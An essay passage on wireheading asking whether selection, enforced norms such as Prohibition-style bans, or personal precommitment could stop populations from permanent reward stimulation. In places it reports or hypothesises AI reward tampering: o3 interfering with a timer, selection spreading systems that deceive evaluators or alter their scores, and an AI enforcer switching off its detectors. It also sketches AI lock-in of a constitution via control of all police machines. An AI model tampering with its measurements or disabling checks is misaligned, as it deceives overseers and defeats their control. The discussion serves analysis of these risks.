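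However, wireheads might not have fewer children. Pearce admits that he may have dismissed wireheading too quickly, because people in the far future might leave everything dull or unpleasant to machines and enjoy uniform bliss. If the machines also conceived and raised children for them, wireheads could have as many descendants as anyone else, and selection would not favor those who refuse.

### What the example takes for granted

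The example assumes that people differ in their willingness to accept, that they pass this difference on to their successors, that there are enough generations for the advantage to build up, and that the population survives in the meantime.

Refusers can multiply only if the population includes some to begin with. If 1 per cent of people are refusers, a colony of 100 people chosen at random has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Everyone in such a colony would accept direct stimulation, and the colony might die out. A large population is much more likely to include refusers, unless its members are all copies of one another.

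Imperfect transmission causes a different problem. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the Price equation, a standard formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change between parent and offspring

Fitness here means the number of successors. If the trait is 1 for refusers and 0 for accepters, its average is the refusers' share. In the first generation of the example, the covariance term raises that share from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. The other term is zero because every child inherits its parents' trait.

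Now let a fraction *m* of the refusers' children become accepters, perhaps out of curiosity about what their parents avoided, while accepters' children never become refusers. With the same advantage of 1.5, the refusers' share settles at

1 − 3*m*

If 1 per cent of refusers' children defect, 97 per cent of the population ends up refusing, but if 10 per cent defect, only 70 per cent does. Once a third defect, refusers die out, even though they have more children than anyone else. If children's attitudes had nothing to do with their parents', the refusers' share would stay at 1 per cent.

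We don't know how strongly children would inherit a willingness to accept the implant, through genes or upbringing. Genetically identical mice differed in how much punishment they would endure for stimulation, which suggests that not all of the variation is genetic. Parents may also choose their children's genes, which Pearce expects to become normal. When he informally asked people to set a future child's typical mood on a scale from −10 to +10, the average answer was about 7 or 8, and a surprising number chose 10. These polls are very weak evidence, but they suggest that parents would select for more pleasure, which is not the same as selecting for resistance to it.

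Refusers can become a larger share of a population even as it dies out. Suppose a population of ten billion starts with 1 per cent refusers. On average, accepters leave half a successor each and refusers leave three-quarters. Because refusers leave 1.5 times as many successors each, they make up 97 per cent of the population after 20 generations, but by then only about 330,000 people are left. After 65 generations there would probably be no refusers. Selection can save a civilisation only if refusers have enough children to replace themselves, which many rich societies don't manage even without an implant.

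### People who live for thousands of years

Selection is weakest in the very long-lived populations that are most at risk from a small temptation repeated every year. Pearce expects medicine to abolish ageing over the next few centuries. The Earth would then fill up, and births would have to be rare and tightly controlled. He thinks selection would still be intense, because nobody would deliberately create a person prone to misery. But that selection would affect only the few people being born. The billions already alive would still get the offer every year, and selection can't change a population whose members neither reproduce nor die.

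A simple model shows how much lifespan matters. Let everyone have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of permanently accepting, and let *d* be the annual chance of dying, which is the same for wireheads and refusers. Each death makes room for one birth, and every newborn starts out as a refuser. The share refusing settles at

*d* / (*d* + 0.001)

| Average lifespan | Share still refusing in the long run |
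|---|---|
| 80 years | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 9% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

In this model everyone is equally tempted, so selection has no effect. Refusers remain common in short-lived populations only because new people keep replacing those who have accepted. If people differed in how tempted they were, selection could raise all the figures except the last, but only slowly. If a generation lasted 1,000 years, refusers in the original example would need 12,000 years to reach 57 per cent.

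Selection wouldn't necessarily remove people who take up wireheading after raising their children. If two women each have three children by the age of 40 and one takes up the implant at 400, selection favours neither, unless her later help would have made a difference to her descendants. In a life of 10,000 years, nearly all the temptation could come after the years that matter for selection, so people might evolve to put off wireheading until their children had grown up.

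### When someone else does the copying

Selection among copied minds could be much faster. Bostrom discusses uploads, which are human minds scanned and run on computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population might double in days or less. If a generation took one day, the refusers in the example would go from 1 to 97 per cent in under three weeks. Copies could also inherit traits almost perfectly, since a computer can check that each copy is identical to the original before running it.

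However, an upload can have offspring without wanting them. Someone who believed bliss was the best thing in the universe could make a million copies of a blissful mind and pay for the computers to run them. Pearce's argument relies on the parents' own lack of interest in raising children, but once other people decide who gets copied, what those people want matters more.

For AI systems, those people are developers and customers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition among developers will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and propagate at different rates. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this selection to domestication, though they agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral"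 and reproduced without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, where people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises without human control.

Developers choosing which AI systems to keep would quickly discard one that put itself into a pleasant state and stopped working. But they judge systems by measured performance, which reward tampering can improve. A developer selecting for program speed, for example, would have favoured OpenAI's o3 when it interfered with the timer. Selection by developers could therefore eliminate idle wireheads and spread systems that are good at manipulating their scores.

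Harris proves a similar result for AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If an AI can gain computing power by deceiving its evaluators, on top of what it earns through real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task rather than by human judgement. That would help against a system that deceives human judges, but not against one that can alter the measurement of its performance.

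His model also allows fitness to fall. An AI may design a successor very unlike itself, and a line of programs could get steadily worse if each one designed a single inferior replacement. Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level the AIs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Without something like this second condition, a system that refused to tamper might still design successors that tampered. Successors may also inherit what earlier systems learned, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls Lamarckian evolution. A system that discovered a trick for raising its own score could then pass it on.

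Developers who notice the problem could select against tampering. But *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that artificial selection against selfish traits may achieve little under competition, because other developers can still build more selfish, more successful systems. The same could happen with tampering if customers couldn't tell a high score from good work.

### What else selection might remove

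Even where selection works against wireheads, it could also remove traits that most people would want to keep. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, give a small but clear example of selection changing a trait that nobody was selecting for. They set up populations of 20 AI agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions.

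One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another charged them for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) they wrote and did not penalise mistakes. The agents evolved to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Their instructions came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". The model needs to write out its working to do hard arithmetic, so selection for brevity also removed the ability to get the answer right. In a third group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy ended at 67 per cent, so rewriting the instructions did not by itself cause the fall. The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them about the payments or gave them feedback.

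Resistance to wireheading might be similarly tied to other traits. Some people might resist because they care more about other things, and others because they get little pleasure from anything. The second kind of resistance would protect a family's birth rate just as well as the first if its members still had children out of duty or habit. Selection would favour either kind, and nobody knows which would be more common.

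Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove much of what makes life worthwhile. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and buy better ones from specialists. An upload might buy one module to do its accounts, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually a third to run its personal life. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves would be like people who grow their own vegetables as a hobby, and would lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and very complex society with no conscious beings in it.

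In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks. Humour, love, games, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone to multiply. Bostrom calls those who keep both consciousness and interests of this kind "eudaemonic agents". A eudaemonic agent may have no desire to wirehead, but like a wirehead, it spends resources on things that don't increase its numbers.

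Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and go extinct, or they might survive in the same numbers but become a shrinking share of the population. For example, ten billion of them could live undisturbed beside ten billion competitors whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year. After a thousand years, only about one agent in 21,000 would be eudaemonic. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the competitors would have taken resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

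### Are human pleasures only temporary?

Bostrom argues that evolution could remove play and love even though it produced them, because present human preferences are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that they don't match what would now leave the most descendants. Someone who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity. Most people don't want to do this, and many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

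Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, people would evolve preferences better suited to modern conditions. They might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop an instinctive dislike of contraception. Cultural change could have the same effect sooner. Average incomes have risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which depends on people reproducing slowly. Uploads that copied themselves freely could multiply faster than any economy could grow, leaving everyone close to subsistence, with little to spare for play.

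Tomasik mentions a friend's suggestion that society is already moving towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. He adds that many human values now resemble wireheading, since they would put us at a disadvantage against a competitor that lacked them. On this view, selection thorough enough to eliminate wireheads would also work against people who stay childless to play the cello. Miller's resistant survivors, who abhor entertainment and contraception, would do much better. Refusers who prevail through competition might also be unpleasant in other ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that human evolution may have favoured aggression, vengefulness and deceit, and that competitive training could favour the same traits in AI systems.

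One optimistic reply, which Bostrom considers, is that play and art would survive because they are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a good joke or poem may show the quality of a mind. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditing firm could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities more efficiently than a poem could. And some hard-to-fake displays, such as gang violence, are not worth keeping.

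Mental modules may also work best in combinations that resemble a human mind, in which case the Outsourcers would gain little by splitting themselves up. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it. He also thinks some eudaemonic agents could survive a conflict by joining the winning side, if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, because the winners would then be unable to betray them.

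A better reply is that enjoyment can make agents more productive. Pearce observes that the happiest people tend to be the most motivated, and a worker who loved the work might well outcompete one who merely endured it. So selection against wireheading need not eliminate pleasure that depends on doing things that help the agent or its descendants. This gives some reason to hope that the survivors would be happy, but less reason to expect them to enjoy music or friendship, which they might find dull.

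Bostrom argues that past progress is a poor reason to trust evolution with the future, and that if decline is the default, preventing it would take global coordination. He doesn't predict either scenario.

### Would the survivors be refusers?

Selection can make refusers common by changing how many agents of each kind there are, but agents inclined to accept the implant still accept it. They need not disappear. Ten billion wireheads kept alive by machines could become a tiny share of a growing population even if none of them gave up the implant.

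Many of the survivors might not be refusing in the relevant sense, which is to understand the offer and still decline it. Some might get so little pleasure from anything that the implant didn't attract them. Others might avoid it because of a taboo they had never examined, or plan to accept it once their children had left home. If they all had the same number of descendants, selection would not favor those who had thought about the offer and turned it down.

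Resistance that evolved against one device might also fail against the next. A family that had refused a crude electrode for 20 generations might still accept an implant that left them energetic and fond of children. Selection might even favour accepting it. If Gómez Emilsson's imaginary wirehead Leona had four children and a refuser had two, Leona's way of life would spread.

Some people could still accept even if the offer never changed. In the model where 1 per cent of refusers' children defect in each generation, 3 per cent of the population accepts however long selection continues. In a population of ten billion, that is 300 million wireheads.

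## Could enforced norms keep a population from wireheading?

A rule could apply to people whom selection does not affect, such as the very long-lived and those who take up the implant after raising their children. It could prevent people from starting or get existing users off the implant, and these two approaches have very different long-run effects.

In the earlier model, everyone has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of accepting the implant permanently. If a ban prevents nine in ten acceptances, 37 per cent of the population still refuses after 10,000 years, compared with almost nobody without the ban. After 100,000 years, almost nobody still refuses even with the ban. If the authorities instead prevent no acceptances but find and disconnect a tenth of all users every year, about 99 per cent of the population is free of the implant at any time, for as long as the policy lasts.

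That assumes former users are no more tempted than anyone else, which is doubtful if the implant produces craving. If a tenth of former users went back each year, half the population would end up wireheading, because everyone would eventually have tried it.

### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | What enforcers must observe | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | That someone uses an implant or wants one | Family, neighbours, a church |
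| Denial of access | Who makes, sells or fits the devices | Licensing bodies, customs officers, AI developers |
| Tax or penalty | How much each person uses | Tax authorities, courts |
| Limit on irreversible use | Whether each user can still stop, and still could want to | Doctors, a review board |
| Monitoring of minds | Activity in the reward system itself | Whoever has access to every mind |

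Denying access has the advantage that enforcers need to watch only the suppliers, not the users. Africa and Ting recommend this approach for AI systems, with developers enforcing it.

A tax can discourage long use without forbidding short use. For example, the first hour each week could be free and each further hour could cost more than the last, making a year of continuous use ruinously expensive. In the 2026 experiment with agents that could reset their own needs, a small charge per press was enough to get them back to their task. But a permanent wirehead may have no income to tax and nothing they want to buy. Prison wouldn't be much of a threat either, since someone with a working implant would be just as happy in a cell, so the only penalty certain to matter to them is losing the implant.

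A limit on irreversible use would let people wirehead as long as they regularly came out and decided again whether to continue, as they do every two years in Nozick's 1974 story. If one user in fifty chose to stay out each time, about 1 per cent of users would leave each year. In the basic model, that exit rate would keep about 91 per cent of the population from wireheading at any time, without forcing anyone to quit. The rule would also have to forbid people to edit away their wish to leave, since those who did would always choose to go back in.

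Monitoring minds would catch secret users, but it would also flag many innocent people. If 1 per cent of ten billion people are wireheading, and a scan correctly classifies 99 per cent of both users and non-users, it will flag 99 million wireheads and 99 million non-users, some of whom might be feeling intense pleasure from love or meditation.

### Why it would be hard to police

Alcohol is bulky, and someone has to brew, move and sell it, so the police can find evidence at each step. Today's brain stimulators are even easier to control because they require a surgeon. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect methods that need no surgery, and a mind running on a computer might need only a few changes to its own code. Those changes would be hard to detect because there would be no smell, no supplier and no victim to complain.

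The tools would also have legitimate uses. Doctors already implant stimulators to treat illness, and the woman with the thalamic electrode tampered with hers. The American ban on alcohol in the 1920s had the same problem. According to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, grape growers could still sell a sugary concentrate, which customers could mix with water and ferment at home. A ban on every device or program that could stimulate a reward system would probably also prevent a good deal of medicine and neuroscience.

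Permanent use might be easier to spot than brief use, though, because the user stops going out. Police who couldn't detect ten minutes with an implant could still notice that someone hadn't left home for a year. A wirehead who kept working and seeing friends, like Gómez Emilsson's imaginary Leona, wouldn't be noticed this way, but would also do less harm to society.

### What Prohibition did to drinking

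The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. The ban destroyed the legal industry. Skeptic reports that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The ban's effect on drinkers is harder to establish, because nobody could keep proper records of illegal sales.

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate how much people drank. They estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal and later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

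Other estimates vary widely. VoxEU's *Legalise it* estimates that alcohol consumption per person fell by 63 per cent between 1910 and 1934, the first full year after repeal. However, the economy was depressed in 1934, and drinking had started to decline before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that the national ban reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by only 10 to 20 per cent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that forbidding alcohol could have made it more attractive, or that smugglers could evade the ban so cheaply that prices barely rose.

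Prohibition probably had some effect, contrary to popular belief. But even a two-thirds cut in the annual chance of accepting the implant, from 0.1 to about 0.033 per cent, would only delay the point at which half the population had accepted it, from about 700 years to about 2,100.

VoxEU argues that Prohibition worked mainly by raising the price of alcohol, much as a large tax would. This is the main reason not to rely on the comparison, because if the implant needed no materials and people could pass on the method by word of mouth, there would be hardly any price for a ban to raise. A drinker also needs a new supply every week, which gives a ban many chances to interfere, whereas an implant bought once might last for life. Both differences suggest that a ban on the implant would work less well than Prohibition did.

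Heroin is a more encouraging comparison. Few of the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam relapsed after returning home, where the drug was illegal and harder to get. The return home itself explains some of this, but access must have mattered too.

According to Skeptic, Prohibition's supporters also expected habitual drinkers to die off while a new generation grew up sober. Instead, novelists and film-makers made drinking fashionable, and many students came to see the ban as a relic of their parents' world. A population that lived for thousands of years couldn't rely on its habitual users dying off.

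### Communities that say no

The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, have limited technology for much longer than the United States kept Prohibition. They accept some devices and reject others. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt describes this as a continuing process, with mobile phones as a recent and much-argued case. Elizabethtown College explains that members promise to obey the resulting rules, called the Ordnung, when they are baptised as adults, knowing that the church may discipline or expel them if they don't.

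By some measures, this has worked well. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports an Amish population of 421,200, up 32 per cent since 2017 and doubling about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church.

Most of that growth comes from the birth rate. If each couple has five children and 85 per cent stay, the community slightly more than doubles in a generation. If each couple had two children and 85 per cent stayed, the community would shrink to about a fifth of its size in ten generations. Converts would add few members. Researchers at Penn State found only 154 people who had joined the Amish from outside in 70 or 80 years. A community of refusers could therefore grow quickly while births were common, but would shrink in a crowded world where people rarely died and had few children.

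MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 per cent of children leave the stricter, more traditional Amish groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. But the traditional groups also live in more secluded places, where the outside world seems more frightening, and leaving is a smaller change for children of progressive families. The figures therefore don't show that strict rules are what keep people from leaving.

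The trouble the Amish have had with phones is the most useful part of the comparison for wireheading. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* points out that a member who buys a forbidden car will soon be found out, so he may want one all his life and never buy it. But a bishop who tells him to put away his smartphone can't easily check whether he has hidden it instead. A working implant would be hard to detect, much more like the phone than the car. Expulsion would also be a poor deterrent against permanent wireheading, because the person expelled would no longer feel any need for the community.

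### Taxes, free riders and Bostrom's singleton

People who want to wirehead might still support a rule against it because they want others to refuse. Skeptic notes that many people who voted for Prohibition drank and considered their own habits blameless. Bostrom's discussion of free riders gives a more respectable reason for supporting such a rule.

Bostrom was writing about a different threat from wireheading, that joyless workers might crowd out agents that enjoy their lives. He argues that many people might want enjoyment to survive in the distant future, but each sees that one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends their resources on something else and enjoyment disappears.

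This applies to wireheading almost unchanged. Suppose a woman, judging by her present aims, values the implant at 50 points and the survival of civilisation at 1,000. Her own decision changes the chance of survival by one in ten billion, which is worth a ten-millionth of a point to her, so she accepts the implant. If all ten billion people reason like this, each gains 50 points and loses 1,000. She could consistently vote for a ban and then break it, and she would have good reason to want the ban enforced against herself as well as her neighbours.

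Bostrom's case for taxes applies less well to wireheading. He calls an outright ban on outsourcing mental tasks crude, because outsourcing is often the most productive option. He would rather tax it and subsidise minds that keep their enjoyment, so that people still outsource where it brings the greatest return. An idle wirehead produces nothing, so a ban on lasting use would not reduce output. The best argument for taxing wireheading instead is that a tax leaves room for brief use and pain relief. A subsidy might do more than a tax or a ban if it went to people who came off the implant or did work that society needed.

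Bostrom claims that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could permanently maintain a policy of protecting enjoyment at the expense of output. A country with such a policy would fall behind its rivals and eventually have to abandon the policy or collapse. He adds that it might abandon the policy much earlier if it foresaw defeat.

With ordinary wireheading, competition between countries would instead support the rule. A country whose citizens wirehead has fewer workers and soldiers, so its rivals gain by keeping their own citizens off the implant. A single world government would remove that support, because no rival could overtake it if it let the rule lapse.

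Bostrom's claim does apply where wireheading gives a competitive advantage. If people wired like Leona worked harder than everyone else, a country that banned her way of life would fall behind one that allowed it. A company that refused to use AI systems that tampered with their scores might lose customers to one that used them, as long as buyers trusted the scores. Preventing wireheading in these cases would require all the competitors to agree, though for the companies accurate measurement might be enough.

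### Who enforces it when the enforcers are tempted?

The Wickersham Commission, a US government inquiry into law enforcement, counted 17,972 appointments to the prohibition service up to June 1930. The service dismissed 1,604 people, about one for every eleven appointments, for causes that included bribery, extortion and breaking the prohibition law. The commission stressed that the figure covered only offences that came to light. In 1920 nearly nine in ten agents earned $2,000 a year or less, and until 1927 even senior agents received no special training.

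Better pay and training would help, but money was only part of the temptation. Officers who seized implants would have them within reach, and any officer could go through a bad year. It would be safer to require several officers to independently approve every access to a device. If one officer in eleven would cheat, two who decided independently would both cheat in about one case in 121.

Pairing officers who are copies of one AI system would add no safety, because whatever corrupted one would probably corrupt the other. An AI whose goal is a low count of detected wireheads can also get the count to zero by switching off the detectors, so the designers would have to give it a goal about the people themselves.

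### What would make a rule last

Suppose a society has a 1 per cent chance each year of repealing its rule. The rule then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Individuals no longer need to resist temptation for millennia, but their institutions need to keep the rule in place that long. People can reinstate a rule after repealing it, but if many took the implant in the meantime and lost interest in politics, too few might care enough to do so.

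Human institutions change partly because their founders die and the next generation wants something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could end this. They call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out how it might be done, assuming one power already dominates the world:

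1. Train an AI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give it authority over all police and military machines, including the job of preventing anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

The last step is like being able to ask the people who wrote a constitution what they meant. Two countries could bind each other by treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to see what they were loyal to. Such a constitution could include a clause against lasting wireheading as easily as any other.

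The scheme depends on someone being able to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. The original must also be sound, because comparing later versions with a flawed original would preserve the flaw. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". No institution has lasted even ten thousand years, so there is no track record to check this against.

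Still, the rule wouldn't need to be permanent from the start. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. If the risk of losing control were 10 per cent in each period, the government would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each period, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

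The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it were 10 per cent in the first period, 5 per cent in the second, about 3.3 per cent in the third, and so on (10 per cent divided by the number of the period), it would shrink towards zero, but the government would still be certain to fall eventually.

This matters for Bostrom's proposal for how a government could enforce its laws across a galaxy, where a message can take thousands of years to arrive. He suggests sending out only colonists who have a basic desire to obey those laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the colonists would check their offspring ever more strictly, so that the chance of defection approached zero. This could keep a rule in force permanently only if the chance fell quickly enough to outweigh the growing number of offspring.

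Bostrom would also delay settlement until the controls were ready, but people who wanted to escape might not wait. Forethought estimates that sending small craft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. It also thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. A colony of wireheads that escaped could then be permanently out of reach.

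If some people left to wirehead, that would be a serious failure for a rule meant to cover everybody, but it might hardly matter for a rule meant to keep civilisation going. Those who leave aren't obviously a threat to those who stay, unless they promote wireheading to them or a machine among them starts gathering resources to protect its pleasure.

Forethought also points out that future governments may not need to police their citizens, because they could design citizens who never want to rebel. A society could likewise create only people with no interest in the implant. By the standard used here, those people would be refusing of their own accord, even though their makers had enforced the norm in advance by designing them that way.

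### Liberty

*The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a claim that many Americans felt Prohibition was an "intolerable abridgement of personal freedom".

Many people objected to the ban even though, according to the same history, it reduced alcohol problems in its early years. Objections to banning the implant would be stronger, because the implant is assumed to be safe and a user lying still is less likely than a drinker to injure someone else.

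One reply is that wireheads may neglect people who depend on them. That justifies making parents wait until their children have grown up, but not banning the implant for everyone. The free-rider argument supports wider restrictions, since people who value civilisation could agree to restrain one another, but it gives no reason to restrain someone who never valued civilisation.

Another reply appeals to the user's own future freedom. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale gives up all later freedom. Editing away one's ability to want anything but the stimulation is fairly similar. But this argument supports only a limit on irreversible use. It does not apply to a contented user who stops every two years and immediately chooses to resume, because that user has not given up any later freedom.

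Enforcing norms against wireheading would also harm some people. The economist David Jacks and his co-authors found that homicides fell by 14.7 per cent when American cities allowed alcohol again after 1933, but they think repeal probably raised deaths overall because more infants died. A milder rule might avoid much of this trade-off. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that partial prohibitions can improve public health substantially with acceptable social harm, even without much enforcement.

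The strongest means of enforcement is also the most dangerous, because a government able to read every mind for signs of forbidden pleasure could also look for disloyalty. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Such a regime might even drop the ban and hand out implants to keep the population quiet.

### What if the rule is a mistake?

If hedonism about welfare is true, a permanent ban on wireheading would deprive every future person of the best life available. Forethought worries more generally that people who can design their successors may make the moral views of their own time permanent. Most people's dislike of wireheading could be one of those views, and status quo bias may explain part of that dislike.

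The usual reply is that a society can repeal a ban later, while a population can't change its mind once everyone has accepted permanent wireheading. This is a good argument for a temporary ban, but not for a locked-in one, which would be just as hard to undo as the outcome it prevented. If hedonism is true, even a temporary ban deprives people who die before it ends of the bliss they could have had. Pearce's higher hedonic set-point might make up for some of that loss.

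A rule that is open to revision can't be certain to last. If a society reviewed its ban on wireheading once a century, with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each time, the ban would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Some repeals might be wise, and others might result from a bad decade. Requiring two votes a generation apart would prevent some of the unwise repeals, and letting small groups of volunteers try the implant temporarily would give voters evidence about its effects.

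### Everyone, or enough?

Bostrom doesn't think a society must discourage every agent that lacks enjoyment, since many would be harmless or useful. It only has to protect enough room for agents that do enjoy things. The same reasoning suggests that a human society could tolerate many wireheads, provided that enough other people remained to run it, raise children and look after the wireheads.

Such a rule would be much easier to enforce. If a society of ten billion needed one billion active members, it could let people wirehead permanently after, say, fifty years of work, and raise the requirement whenever the number of active members fell too low. Officials would need to count who was working, which is far simpler than finding out who was secretly wireheading, and the society could tolerate a few million cheats. It would still have to decide who must wait, and people might resent waiting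 while their friends went ahead.

A single AI system in charge of everything has none of this slack, and it would probably be powerful enough to defeat any tax or inspector. Its designers would have to keep the reward mechanism out of its reach before giving the system power, or build a system that didn't want to tamper with the mechanism.

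## Could agents preserve their own refusal?

An agent that doesn't want to wirehead can try to make sure it never will, without waiting for a government to ban it. The classic example is Ulysses, whose ship had to pass the Sirens, singers who lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly.

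The social theorist Jon Elster did much to make the Ulysses story a standard example. In "Ulysses Revisited", a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says people may want protection from passion, changes in their preferences, and inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or avoid learning that it exists, though not knowing about the implant wouldn't count as refusing it.

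In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes a hotel guest who doesn't want to watch a film tonight but knows he will change his mind by the evening, so he asks for a room without a television. Schelling says he would even pay extra for that room. An agent that expects to want the implant one day, and would rather it didn't, has the same reason to act early.

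### What happens when people bind themselves

Several countries let gamblers add themselves to a register of people whom licensed operators must turn away. Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023. According to *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025), 53,308 people had signed up by December 2025, and 38 per cent had chosen a lifetime ban. To leave early, they must normally wait three months, talk to a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a declaration, and wait another week. Only about 2 per cent have left early, but the register has been open for just over two years. If 1 per cent of the people still under lifetime bans cancelled each year, half the bans would be gone after 69 years.

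People can also gamble while they remain on a register. Sweden's scheme, Spelpaus, is stricter, because people can extend a period of exclusion but can't cancel it, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*. Even so, in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023), 49 per cent of the self-excluders surveyed had gambled while excluded. In *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022), 41 out of 60 self-excluded patients seeking treatment had done so, most of them on unlicensed websites.

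British results look much better. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports that three-quarters of users stopped gambling online after registering. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that about 8 per cent of users had bet with unlicensed operators. The Swedish survey asked a broader question, which covered lottery tickets and other gambling outside the scheme. None of these figures comes from a comparison with similar gamblers who didn't sign up, so it's hard to say how much difference the registers made.

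Gamstop, which runs the British self-exclusion register for online gambling, reports that sign-ups typically fell while England were playing in the 2026 World Cup and often rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. People seem to bind themselves once the excitement is over, though some were probably just busy watching the match. Losing money also gives gamblers a reason to sign up. Someone with a perfect implant would have no losses and the pleasure would not wear off, so they would have to bind themselves before they first tried it.

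Some medicines bind people more directly. Naltrexone blocks the effects of heroin and other opioids, so a person who takes it gets little or nothing from those drugs. *Evaluating the antagonist effect of naltrexone implant via opioid challenge tests* finds that few patients keep taking the tablets. An injection lasts about four weeks, according to Kunøe, Opheim and colleagues (2016), in *Design of a randomized controlled trial of extended-release naltrexone versus daily buprenorphine-naloxone*. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving up at each dose. The chance of giving up at least once in a year is then about 31 per cent with daily tablets and about 1 per cent with monthly injections.

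Real patients give up much more often than that. *2012 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a 24-week Russian trial with 250 people who had just been through detoxification. Of those given naltrexone injections, 53 per cent completed the trial, against 38 per cent of those given a placebo, and 36 per cent stayed off opioids from the fifth week on, against 23 per cent. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises a ten-week trial of a naltrexone implant, in which 52 per cent of urine tests were free of opioids, against 20 per cent with a placebo. *The effects of naltrexone on retention in treatment and being opioid-free*, which pools many trials, found no significant benefit overall, though injections did keep more people in treatment.

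Disulfiram, by contrast, makes people ill if they drink alcohol. *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* found that it helped in trials where patients knew what they were taking but not in blinded ones, probably because people on the placebo also feared getting ill. Supervision makes a large difference. *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse* (Brewer and Streel, 2025) mentions patients who evade or sabotage the treatment.

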